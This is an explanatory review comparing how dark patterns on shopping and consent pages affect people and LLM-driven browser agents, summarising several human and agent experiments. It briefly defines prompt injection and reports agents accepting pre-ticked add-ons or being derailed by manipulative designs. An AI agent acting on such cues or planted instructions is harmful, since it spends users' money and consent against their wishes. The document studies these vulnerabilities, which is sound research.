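# How AI agents' vulnerability to manipulation differs from human consumers'

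## What is a manipulative web page, and how does an AI agent read one?

A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception or pressure to steer users toward a choice that benefits the site but goes against their interests or intentions. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, and researchers have since documented such designs in shops, games, social media, streaming services and cookie banners. These designs were developed for human customers, but AI agents now visit the same pages. An AI agent of this kind is a language model connected to a browser that reads pages and clicks, types and buys on a user's instructions. Some agents are built into their own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. A page built to fool a person may not fool an agent, and if it does, it may work through a different mechanism.

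Manipulative web pages are common. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used a crawler to check about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns, spread over 11% of the sites. These figures are a minimum, because the crawler read only text and missed most tricks of colour and layout. More than half of the patterns were low-stock messages and countdown timers. The researchers monitored the 393 timers over five days and found that 157 were fake, because either the timer reset and the offer stayed the same, or the offer was still available after the timer ran out. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, report that a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and foreign consumer agencies found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites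 and mobile apps it covered.

### The main kinds

Ten kinds of manipulation cover nearly everything researchers have tested on agents. Most of the examples come from real shops in the 2019 crawl or from pages that Guo, Wolfe and colleagues altered to test people and agents in *SusBench* (2026).

| Kind | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency and scarcity | Sets a deadline or announces short supply | A 60-minute timer on an offer that stays open afterwards |
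| Social proof | Reports what other shoppers buy, view or like | A notice of how many people are viewing the item |
| Confirmshaming | Makes refusing feel foolish or guilty | "No thanks, I like paying full price" |
| Misdirection | Uses colour, size or position to favour one option | A working opt-out in grey, so that it looks disabled |
| Preselection | Ticks the seller's preferred option in advance | A $99.99-a-year membership, selected by default |
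| Hidden information | Buries a cost or condition | An extra fee that appears only after a click on a line of text |
| Trick wording | Confuses the reader about what a choice means | A button reading "I do not want no notification" |
| Sneaking | Slips goods or charges into the order | A $3.99 greeting card in the basket of a buyer who declined cards |
| Obstruction | Makes the choice the site dislikes hard work | A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel |
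| Forced action | Presents an unrelated step as the price of going on | "Download the app", above a faint "Continue on web" |

Researchers draw the borders between these categories in different places. Mathur and colleagues file confirmshaming and trick wording under misdirection. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), a set of 700 test tasks for agents, does the same, and also puts some pre-ticked options under sneaking and others under forced action. Guo and colleagues put all of these in separate categories. Figures for "misdirection" from two experiments may therefore describe quite different designs.

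A cruder division turns out to matter more for comparing people with agents. Overt patterns work by visible pressure: the countdown, the shaming button, the popularity claim. Covert patterns work by going unnoticed or misread, like the pre-ticked box, the hidden fee and the double negative. This is how Guo and colleagues use the words. Mathur and colleagues have a narrower sense of "covert", in which the design has to hide its influence, and it produces nearly the opposite sorting: a sneaked greeting card is not covert, since the buyer can see it in the basket, while a countdown partly is, since some buyers never realise that it is hurrying them. The newer sense suits the comparison better, because it turns on what a buyer has to notice, and people and agents notice different things. (Obstruction fits neither box very well. The customer sees the obstacle perfectly clearly and pays in effort.)

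Cuvin and colleagues call a design a dark pattern only if it is manipulative, intentional and part of the interface itself, which excludes clumsy layouts, ordinary advertising and phishing. A truthful "best seller" label would not qualify either. It is a nudge, meaning a cue or arrangement that shifts choices without removing options or changing prices.

Prompt injection differs from dark patterns because an attacker plants text in a page that instructs the agent, for instance, to abandon its task for another. A dark pattern contains no instructions for the agent, and its designer usually had only human visitors in mind.

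### From page to click

Ersoy and colleagues reviewed the papers, documentation and source code of popular agents and found that they all follow the same cycle of observing, planning and acting. The scaffold, the software around the model, first collects the current state of the page and puts it in a prompt with the user's goal and some standing instructions. The model then outputs the next action, and an automation program carries it out in the browser by clicking, scrolling, typing or going to another address. The cycle repeats on the changed page until the model judges that the goal is met or the agent reaches a limit, which was 15 steps in Cuvin and colleagues' tests.

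The model works from a series of snapshots of the page. It cannot consider anything the scaffold leaves out, and everything the scaffold includes, including sales language, arrives in the same prompt as the user's request.

The still images come in three common forms. One is a plain screenshot, and the model responds with the coordinates of the spot to click. The Anthropic and OpenAI agents that Guo and colleagues tested worked this way. An agent that receives only plain screenshots is called a screenshot-only agent.

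An agent can also read the page's code. Raw HTML is verbose and soon becomes impractical on a real shopping site, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), so many scaffolds use the accessibility tree instead. This is an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, with the role and name of each heading, link, checkbox and button. The scaffold numbers every element, and the model gives the number in its reply, as in "click [1582]", an example from *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). The outline depends on the site's labelling, which is often patchy, so many designs add a picture of the page.

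The remaining form combines a screenshot with the accessibility tree. The scaffold draws numbered boxes around the clickable elements in the screenshot, and the numbers match the entries in the tree, according to the agent instructions printed in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025). Agents that receive the page's text and structure are page-code agents, whether or not they also receive a screenshot.

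*TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. The tree keeps the words but loses most of the page's visual appearance. For example, a row of links that a person recognizes at a glance as a menu becomes a list of entries such as "[12] link 'Preferences', clickable".

### Buying a kettle

Suppose a user wants a 1.7-litre kettle for no more than £40. An invented shop has one at £34.99, with a "Best seller" badge and a red clock counting down from five minutes. Further down, below the edge of the window, is a ticked box for a £6.99 warranty. Before checkout a club offer pops up, with a large green button for joining and a small grey line for declining: "No thanks, I enjoy overpaying". In an accessibility tree the product page would come out roughly like this:

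```
[12] heading 'Swift kettle, 1.7 litres'
     StaticText 'Best seller'
     StaticText '£34.99'
     StaticText 'Offer ends in 04:52'
[15] checkbox 'Add 3-year warranty, £6.99', checked
[16] button 'Add to basket'
```

A hurried person landing on the page notices the countdown clock first, because it is red and its digits are changing. An agent that uses only screenshots gets a still picture in which the clock is red but not moving. An agent that uses only the tree gets the words "Offer ends in 04:52", without the colour, and sees the countdown progress only as a lower number at its next step.

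The badge reaches all of them. To the person it is one more sticker on a page full of stickers. In the tree it is a line of text directly under the product's name, and nothing marks it as less weighty than the price. (If the shop drew the badge as an image and gave it no text description, a text-only agent may get nothing at all.)

The person scrolls past the pre-ticked warranty box on her way to the button. Several participants in an experiment by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, described scanning a page for whatever "jumps out", and a ticked box in small type does not. The screenshot-only agent can't see the box until it scrolls. A page-code agent may have the box from the start, with the word "checked" in the text, because some scaffolds include the off-screen parts of a page, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. But an agent that notices a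 pre-ticked box may not untick it. Some of the agents that Tang and colleagues tested remarked on one and left it alone.

The pop-up shows a person a big green button and a grey line of text containing a jibe. She may well dismiss it by reflex before reading either, a habit some of Guo and colleagues' participants admitted to. An agent that sees only screenshots gets the same contrast of size and colour. An agent that reads the accessibility tree gets just two entries, a button and a link, with the jibe as the link's name. Because that name is the agent's main clue to what the link does, a very literal agent could take the jibe as a statement of preference.

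At checkout the basket holds two items and the total is £41.98, which is over the £40 limit. The person might notice, or she might go straight to paying. Either agent receives both items and the total as plainly as anything else on the page, and the limit is in the same prompt. The outcome depends on whether the model compares the total with the limit.

### Two meanings of "vulnerable"

There are two ways to score this shopping trip, and researchers use the language of susceptibility for both.

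One way to measure a dark pattern's effect is to check whether the buyer did what the designer wanted. Cuvin and colleagues report an effectiveness rate, the share of attempts in which the dark pattern got its intended outcome, whether or not the agent also completed the task. If an agent sent to buy a kettle also buys the warranty promoted by a dark pattern, it has completed its task, but the pattern has still worked. Guo and colleagues report the reverse, an avoidance rate, which is the share of encounters in which the person or agent did not do what the pattern was designed to produce. They exclude runs in which nobody responded to the pattern.

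The other way is to measure how far a cue moves a choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents two product pages in separate tabs and had them put the better product in the basket. The agents received the code for the visible part of each page, but no picture. In some runs the researchers added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!", and measured how much this changed the product's chance of being chosen. If 50 agents in 100 choose the Swift kettle without the label and 70 choose it with the label, the shift is 20 percentage points. A shift like this can occur without anyone being cheated, since the label could be true and the kettle excellent.

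The first measure suits the warranty, which the user never asked for. It works poorly for the label, because an agent may buy the labelled kettle for its price and be counted as manipulated by a label that had no effect. Control pages guard against this error. When Cuvin and colleagues reran their generated tasks without the dark patterns, the unwanted outcome never occurred. The measures can also disagree in the other direction. An agent could turn down a "popular" club membership every time and still strongly favour whichever kettle has the badge, so it could accurately be described both as resisting social proof and as being swayed by it.

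### Why agents might do better, or worse

The hope that software will resist manipulation better than human shoppers predates current AI agents. In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) pointed out that an algorithm that shops for people "is never tired or stressed" and will not be tempted by the chocolate next to the till. Guo and colleagues similarly observe that today's agents lack emotions, fatigue and wandering attention. On this view, an agent would not panic at a countdown or feel shamed by the wording of a button. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2026), in *Agentic AI and consumers*, likewise hopes that agents will lighten the mental load of shopping, though it lists manipulation among the risks.

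In 2017, however, Gal and Elkin-Koren were thinking largely of algorithms that weigh a set of factors, so that the colour of the packaging counts only if somebody includes it. A language model has no such set of factors. The badge, the clock and the jibe all enter the prompt, and nobody has decided in advance that the model should ignore them. Gal and Elkin-Koren did accept that algorithms might be vulnerable to new forms of manipulation that a human buyer would avoid.

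There are reasons to expect agents' vulnerability to differ from people's. People use contrast, movement, grouping and long experience of bad websites to work out what a page is designed to make them do. Tang and colleagues note that agents that read page code tend to take elements in the order of the source, and that agents that read pictures of the page often fail to work out which elements belong together. An agent may also take a misleading sentence literally. If it is focused on finishing a task, such as buying a kettle, it can place the order with an unrequested warranty included and treat the task as complete.

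## How strongly do these designs affect people?

The value of an agent's resistance to pressure and trickery depends on how strongly they affect people. If people already ignore countdown clocks, an agent that ignores them too gains its user nothing. Researchers were measuring these effects on people before anyone tested agents. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) found broad agreement among the experiments that dark patterns change what people do, but the size of the change varies hugely. Some of the variation probably comes from different products and samples, but a fair amount seems to depend on the kind of design. A hidden or confusing way out tends to influence people a lot, and visible pressure tends to influence them less.

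### A subscription nobody asked for

The best-known evidence comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a 2021 paper by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. In its first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults filled in a survey about privacy. They were then told that the survey company had enrolled them in an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly, and they had to accept or refuse it. The participants thought their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but nobody paid anything and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

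Some participants saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11% of them accepted. A mild version recommended accepting and replaced the decline button with one that read "Other options". Anyone who pressed it had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data. In that version, 26% accepted. An aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people had to sit through and a confusingly worded final question, and 42% accepted. That is a little under four times the control rate, although the law school's account gives "more than four times". Raising the price of the plan hardly changed acceptance among people who saw the dark patterns.

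These effects are large, but each version combined several tricks, so the 42% can't be attributed to any one of them. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tricks separately in a second experiment. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to sign up.

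The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild version more than doubled sign-ups without a backlash. Real shops have to worry about losing angry customers, so the mild version may be the better guide to what people meet online.

### The missing reject button

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested people in a setting closer to ordinary browsing than an offer at the end of a survey. The researchers gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed a cookie-consent pop-up on every fourth page address they visited, and asked them to answer according to their real preferences. Each person answered 32 pop-ups, in eight designs, over several days or weeks.

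Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page, while keeping "accept all", raised acceptance by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page and by 23 for banners that did not. People could still refuse by clicking through to a second page, but 93% of all interactions stayed on the first. Showing detailed choices on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 points, depending on the details shown.

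Blocking the page with a pop-up, the more obviously pushy design, did not change how often people accepted. But participants left banners unanswered almost four times as often as pop-ups that blocked the page.

The sample was only forty people, mostly young and university-educated, and many were recruited from a computer science mailing list. The researchers argue that this makes the result a best case, because such people ought to understand consent pop-ups better than most. It seems reasonable that they know more, but it is less clear that the design affects them less. People with firm views on privacy have more reason to look for the reject button, so removing it could prevent more refusals among them.

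*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment that seems to contradict this one. Participants agreed to 93.8% of the requests they saw on news websites, and only 4.0% of participants changed their answer from one design to another. Pre-selecting "Agree", visually emphasizing it, or obstructing the alternative had no substantial effect.

Nearly everyone accepted under every design, which left few refusals for a dark pattern to convert. The experiment could therefore reveal little about how strong such designs are, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they don't work. The best estimate was that obstruction multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.5, but the plausible range ran from halving the odds to multiplying them by more than 18. The experiment does show that some people will click "Agree" with little or no manipulation.

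Defaults can have an even stronger effect. An experiment by Utz and colleagues, summarised by Nouwens and colleagues, found that acceptance of tracking rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the site ticked the options in advance. This is probably because many visitors press the submit button without touching the boxes, which counts as consent if the boxes are already ticked and refusal if they aren't.

### Do people panic at countdown timers?

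Timers and low-stock messages made up more than half of the dark patterns in the 2019 crawl of shopping sites, so sellers evidently think these tactics work. The usual explanation is that a deadline alarms buyers, who then buy before thinking. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (2022) opens with a shopper who is undecided about a pair of shoes, reads "Low supply. Buy now!" and fears the shoes will sell out.

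According to Guo and colleagues' review of earlier work, Koh and Seah found that countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. In the first experiment of *Dark patterns in online shopping*, every dark pattern raised the impulse to buy compared with a plain page. However, the participants were only imagining the purchase of a single product, so they could feel that impulse without having to spend any money.

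Other results conflict with these findings. The act-now messages in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment did not increase sign-ups. *Deceptive, Disruptive, No Big Deal* (2024) tested 30 people in Japan in a simulated shop and scored how deceptive each design proved, with higher scores meaning more deceptive. Low-stock indicators scored 0.28, among the lowest, while a fee described in confusing language scored 0.96.

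Habituation may be part of the reason. Earlier research by Shaw found that travel sites had used scarcity and popularity messages so heavily that consumers had learned to ignore them, even on other kinds of site (described in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021).

These results may be compatible, because a deadline gives people a reason to hurry only if they already half want the product. Shoes in the right size might really sell out, whereas an identity-theft plan offered uninvited at the end of a survey will presumably still exist tomorrow, and people who don't want it can let the deadline pass. If so, timers would lead some people who were already close to buying to buy sooner, or to buy when they otherwise wouldn't have, but would do little for offers people never wanted. No experiment here tests this directly, so it remains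 a guess.

Calling the response to countdown timers "panic" goes well beyond the evidence. People may buy more under a timer because they are alarmed, or because they calmly conclude that the discount is about to end, which is sensible if they don't know the timer is fake. The distinction matters for AI agents because software that cannot feel alarm could still draw that conclusion. Research on the question is also at an early stage. *The Time is Ticking* (2023), which tested fake countdowns on 245 people in a simulated shop, described the effect of such timers on buying as largely unknown.

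### Recognising a trick and complying anyway

Most people can recognise a countdown or a scarcity notice as an attempt to influence them. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues surveyed 406 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They showed each person ten screens adapted from real services, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each, and asked what on the screen might influence behaviour. After explaining the tricks, they asked participants how likely each design was to influence them, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the results for seven of the nine screens with dark patterns.

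| Design | Identified it correctly | Average self-rated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page with high-demand and limited-time messages | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 |
| Shoe page with a played-down cheaper option and prominent insurance | 54% | −0.49 |
| Next episode that plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| Flight form with a pre-selected option and confusing opt-out wording | 40% | −0.14 |
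| Account page that disguises a relevant option | 16% | 0.36 |
| Single button that bundles several consents | 14% | 0.36 |

The two designs that most people identified, the hotel page and the shaming button, are both overt. Far fewer people identified the covert ones, even though these participants were looking for manipulation, which shoppers generally aren't. Only 59% of participants found five or more of the nine designs.

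People did not always expect to resist the tricks they could easily spot. More participants spotted the trick on the hotel page than on any other screen, yet they rated only automatic playback as more influential. One participant, writing about video streaming and booking accommodation, said they were "definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it". The shaming button was also easy to spot, but participants rated it the least influential, and most thought it wouldn't work on them.

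The ratings in this survey are participants' predictions about themselves, since nobody bought or refused anything. People are not especially good at such predictions, and these participants thought that manipulative designs affected other people more than themselves. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that shaming fails. By contrast, confirmshaming scored 0.86 in the Japanese experiment, near the top of the scale, and Luguri and Strahilevitz found that loaded wording worked moderately well.

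Recognition seemed to help a little, as participants who identified more of the patterns rated themselves slightly less likely to fall for them. How far consumers can protect themselves is politically disputed. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, describes sceptics who think that motivated consumers can look after themselves and governments need not step in.

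The consent experiment provides some evidence against the sceptics' view. When Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own answers, 25 of the 40 said the answers did not fully match their ideal privacy settings. The reason they gave most often was the design of the pop-up. Schaffner and colleagues reviewed interventions meant to weaken the effect of dark patterns on users and found that most had failed.

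### Age and education

There is some evidence that older and less educated people are more vulnerable. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs. Koh and Seah found that older consumers responded more to timers and low-stock messages. In the British survey, people under about 40 identified more dark patterns than the oldest group did, and the youngest adults identified about one more out of nine. People with a high school education or less identified slightly fewer than people with a bachelor's degree or vocational training, and people with postgraduate education did no better than that second group.

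But resisting a trick is a different ability from identifying one, and it is much less strongly linked to personal characteristics. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues found no significant relationship between age or education and how likely people thought they were to be influenced. *Deceptive, Disruptive, No Big Deal* also found no significant relationship when it compared participants' overall scores, although a sample of 30 could miss all but a very strong link. The wider review by Schaffner and colleagues carries more weight. It found that the effect of a dark pattern rarely correlated significantly with personal characteristics, and that the designs affected nearly all the populations in the experiments to a similar degree.

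Effects seem to vary more between designs than between people, so a single figure for how strongly a given design affects "people" is less misleading than it might sound.

### Habit, attention and other explanations

Psychologists have proposed many explanations for these effects. It is much easier to measure whether a design works than why it works, and the evidence for the explanations is very uneven.

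Some of the best evidence is for limited attention, because researchers can record what people look for. Participants in the consent experiment opened the "more options" page only 7% of the time. They ignored scrollable lists of data uses or companies more than two thirds of the time, even when the lists were in front of them. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything a user must interact with to see "might as well not exist".

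Habit is almost as well supported. A person who gives every cookie banner the same answer, regardless of its design, is probably no longer deciding. This fits the near-universal acceptance on the news websites. It also fits the consent experiment, where one group of participants said they always accepted because they wanted to make the window go away. Neither experiment can rule out that some of these people don't mind tracking, and the participants who always accepted said their answers matched their preferences.

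People tend to stay with whatever option is already in place. This default effect is very well established, but its cause is less clear. A person may leave a box ticked because she missed it, because unticking it is a nuisance, or because she takes the tick as a recommendation. Each cause requires a different defence, and an acceptance rate alone doesn't show which one applies.

The evidence for fatigue comes mainly from what people say. Participants in the consent experiment complained that the pop-ups came too often and wore them down, and they resented having to deal with one before they could reach the site. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* similarly warns that harmful designs can make decisions needlessly complex and create friction. Fatigue plausibly explains why obstruction works, since people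 must make an effort each time they refuse, and the effort that follows from giving in, if any, comes later.

Researchers mostly infer the two emotional mechanisms, loss aversion and embarrassment. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, is the standard explanation for why an expiring discount should make people buy sooner. A low-stock message could equally work by suggesting that the product is popular, and purchase figures do not separate the two explanations. Embarrassment is the standard explanation for confirmshaming, but it fits poorly with a survey in which people rated the shaming button as the least influential design. Where shaming does work, the cause may be something other than embarrassment, such as awkward wording that makes the refusal take longer to understand than the button for accepting.

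The hope that AI agents will resist these designs because they lack emotions fits best with the explanations that have the least direct evidence. Many of the mistakes human shoppers make involve no strong feeling, such as overlooking a checkbox or clicking out of habit.

### How far an ordinary nudge moves people

Popularity labels, reminders and other nudges need a separate baseline because many of them are honest. The best figures come from public services. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. These teams apply behavioural science to government work. A typical trial changed the wording of a letter or email, for instance to encourage people to repair their homes or rejoin a savings plan.

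On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17.2% to 18.6%. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

Selective publication explains about 70% of that gap, according to the 2022 estimate. Researchers and journals favour trials with a clear result, and a small trial gets one only if the effect is large or chance exaggerates it. The journal trials were small, with 484 people in the typical treatment group, against about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. In an earlier version of the analysis, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Most of the rest of the gap came from differences in the nudges themselves. For example, the academics more often met people face to face, while the nudge units relied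 on letters and emails.

The same bias could easily have inflated the published effects of dark patterns, since many of those experiments are small too. Shops could determine whether it has by running their own tests on millions of customers, but they have little reason to publish the results.

The 1.4-point figure carries over only partly to shops, because a government letter about home repairs differs from a flashing clock beside a discounted kettle. DellaVigna and Linos also left changes of default out of their main analysis to keep the nudges comparable, so the figure doesn't cover pre-ticked boxes. They regard it as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because the nudge units could rarely change defaults, which tend to have larger effects, and partly because an organisation can test several nudges and keep the best one, which a shop can do too.

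As a rough calculation, suppose that a countdown timer moves people about as much as one of those letters. An agent completely immune to timers would then save 14 users in every 1,000 from a purchase they would not otherwise have made. If the timer were as strong as the average nudge in the academic journals, the number would be 87. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens added about 300 sign-ups per 1,000 people, and immunity to pressure alone would not prevent most of those. To refuse that plan, an agent has to find the option to decline behind "Other options" and then read the last question correctly.

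## What happens when people and agents are given the same pages?

How often a dark pattern works depends so much on its design that an agent's score means little without a human score from the same pages. Three experiments measured both. Tang and colleagues found that people and agents struggled with many of the same designs. Guo and colleagues detected no overall difference between people and agents. Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns worked about twice as often on agents as on people, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' result.

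### The pages, the people and the agents

Tang and colleagues built 16 small websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube and put one dark pattern on each. They took the patterns from a published taxonomy, leaving out nine that overlapped with others, didn't suit a short experiment or were hard to measure in a standard way. Each visitor had an ordinary task, such as buying a product, subscribing to a creator or posting a comment. Each pattern appeared on only one site, so the result for "shaming" comes from one shaming message in one setting.

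Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to alter particular pages on 55 live shopping, food, travel and media sites as they loaded, for instance by adding a protection plan above the shop's own "Add to cart" button. A language model drafted the code for each alteration, and a researcher corrected it until it looked and behaved like part of the site. The study had 123 of these designs, of nine types, and 313 tasks that each led through one of them. When the researchers asked afterwards, 25 of the 29 human participants thought the pop-ups and protection plans came from the sites themselves.

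Cuvin and colleagues ran 600 of their 700 tasks on shops, booking sites and information pages written by language models, and the other 100 on saved copies of real sites. Each task on a generated site also had a control version without the dark pattern.

None of the three teams told people in advance that the experiment was about manipulation. Tang and colleagues recruited 22 people, with an average age of 31, and all but one had at least a bachelor's degree. Guo and colleagues recruited 29 people through social media, university mailing lists and posters. The participants were 18 to 37 years old, and each did 10 to 20 shopping tasks on a laptop in a campus meeting room. Cuvin and colleagues hired 200 adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and collected 1,600 completed tasks from them.

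The studies overlap more in the agents they tested than in the people. Tang and colleagues ran four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) in the Browser Use scaffold, and also tested two agents built specifically to operate computers, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. Guo and colleagues tested Browser Use with three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), along with the developer versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. Cuvin and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models in a plain scaffold adapted from an earlier research agent. They also tested two ready-made combinations, Browser Use with OpenAI's o3 and Magnitude (a screenshot-only agent) with Claude Sonnet 4.

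### Three ways of keeping score

All three teams asked whether the dark pattern got its way, but they treated the awkward cases differently.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a buyer could avoid the pattern by, for example, choosing "No, thanks" over "Start free trial" or changing an option the site had preselected. Guo and colleagues excluded runs in which the buyer never responded to the pattern, which made up 3.5% of people's runs and between 6% and 13% of the agents' runs. Some of these buyers had ignored part of the instructions and so never reached the altered page. Others hit a practical problem, such as an agent trying to order at night from a coffee shop that had closed.

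Cuvin and colleagues counted every attempt, even those in which the agent got lost before reaching the dark pattern. Those attempts therefore count as cases where the pattern did not work.

In Tang and colleagues' study, the OpenAI and Anthropic agents sometimes stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for instance before accepting terms of service, but no user was there to answer. The researchers recorded this as ending the task, a third outcome besides avoiding the pattern or falling for it. They had also told every agent that it could give up if it got stuck, because they reasoned that a person who abandons an irritating page has avoided the trick on it.

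### The overall results

The table shows all the results as the share of encounters in which the dark pattern worked. The human figure for Tang and colleagues is a simple average over the 16 patterns, and their agent figures count a pause as a case where the pattern did not work.

| Pages | On people | On agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: 16 mock sites | 28% | Operator 0%; Claude Computer Use 13%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 38% each |
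| Guo and colleagues: 55 live sites | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |
| Cuvin and colleagues: generated sites | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues: saved real sites | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |

People fell for roughly three dark patterns in ten in all three experiments, whether they were online shoppers in a campus meeting room, participants on Zoom or Prolific recruits. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the three sets of pages contained different mixtures of tricks. But it does mean that the experiments' results differ almost entirely in how agents responded.

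Guo and colleagues' human participants avoided 67.5% of the patterns they met. The best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5, avoided 68.3%, and the weakest, Anthropic's, avoided 62.4%. A statistical test across people and all five agents gave a p-value of 0.18. If all six were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time, so the results are not firm evidence that any of them is better overall.

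The same analysis did find that the pattern of successes and failures differed from one kind of trick to another (p below 0.001). For example, agents that read only screenshots did relatively well on disguised advertisements and badly on pop-ups. But none of the 135 pairwise comparisons of people and agents within each kind of trick was statistically significant. With so many comparisons, a few differences will look large by chance, so each has to meet a stricter threshold, and about 35 encounters per kind of trick is too few to meet it.

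On Cuvin and colleagues' pages, the gap between agents and people is much too large to be due to chance, and it also appears in how often they completed the task. With the dark patterns removed, every agent reached the user's goal at least 98.7% of the time. When the dark patterns were present, agents' success rates fell to between 20% and 37%, compared with 81% for people. The agents could therefore use the pages, and the dark patterns derailed them.

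On the 16 mock sites, Operator fell for nothing outright. It avoided 11 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Its avoidance rate is 100% if those pauses count as successes and 69% if they don't, while people avoided 72%. Counting pauses as failures is harsh, because asking the user is often the right thing to do, but a pause protects the user only if the user then gives the right answer.

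Tang and colleagues tested something close to this by having people supervise the agent. Each participant did eight of the tasks alone and, for the other eight, watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Supervision raised average avoidance from 72% to about 85%. The researchers write that it helped on 14 of the 16 patterns, but their table shows 10 better, four unchanged and two worse. (*Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a university news article by Tran about the experiment, reports that supervisors fell for the patterns more often, which the table contradicts.) On the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided alone, supervised runs avoided the trick 98% of the time on average. On the five where it had stopped to ask, the decision passed to a person, and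 the average was only 54%. Supervisors also followed the agent's path so closely that they missed things elsewhere on the page, and several complained that they could see what the agent was doing but not why.

### Does the parity result hold up?

Guo and colleagues' experiment has three weaknesses that could make its result misleading, but none of them does much to explain why Cuvin and colleagues found something so different.

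The first is who took part. Guo and colleagues warn that young, well-educated, frequent online shoppers may not represent everyone else. Several participants described habits that such people might well have picked up, such as closing anything that pops up "even if it's good for me". But if these participants were better than average at dodging dark patterns, then the average shopper would do worse than 67.5%, and the agents would come out ahead of people. That moves the result further from Cuvin and colleagues' finding. (The evidence that age or education affects resistance is weak in any case.)

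Secondly, the experiment could have missed a real difference. People met about 300 patterns, and each agent met slightly fewer. If the encounters were independent, the 5-point gap between people and the weakest agent is compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for the agent to a 13-point advantage for people. The best agent could be anywhere from about 8 points ahead of people to 7 points behind. A 13-point difference would matter a great deal to somebody who lets an agent do all their shopping, but it is far smaller than a two-to-one gap, which the data rule out on these pages.

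The average also includes kinds of trick that almost everyone resisted or almost everyone fell for. Almost everyone could decline an offer whose button was more prominent, and hardly anyone opened the line of text that hid an extra fee. Tasks like these bring all the average scores closer together, which makes differences harder to see.

The remaining weakness concerns OpenAI's agent, which often stopped to ask for permission. To keep the tasks moving, Guo and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, stand in for the user. It said "yes" to every permission request, declined offers of further help, and otherwise told the agent to do whatever it thought most appropriate. This removed a safeguard, since an attentive user might have refused some of those requests. The agent's 63.7% therefore probably understates how well it would do with such a user. Judging by the people who supervised Operator,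 real users also say yes too easily, so the understatement may be small. Correcting for it would again raise the agents' results, moving them away from Cuvin and colleagues' result.

### Same models, different pages

The two teams tested some different agents, but that doesn't fully explain their different results, because several models appear in both experiments and their scores differ greatly between the two.

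| | Dark pattern worked, Guo and colleagues | Dark pattern worked, Cuvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | 31.7% (Browser Use) | 70.8% (plain scaffold) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% (Browser Use) | 75.6% (plain scaffold) |
| OpenAI's own agent | 36.3% | 41.7% (60 tasks) |
| Anthropic's own agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.6% | 46.6% (60 tasks) |

For GPT-5 and Gemini, both the scaffold and the pages changed, so either could explain the difference. The last two rows are more informative because the agents are nearly the same in both columns. At first, these rows seem to make the puzzle much smaller. OpenAI's agent fell for 42% of the patterns on Cuvin and colleagues' pages, but with only 60 tasks, the plausible range is about 30% to 54%, which barely includes the human figure of 31%.

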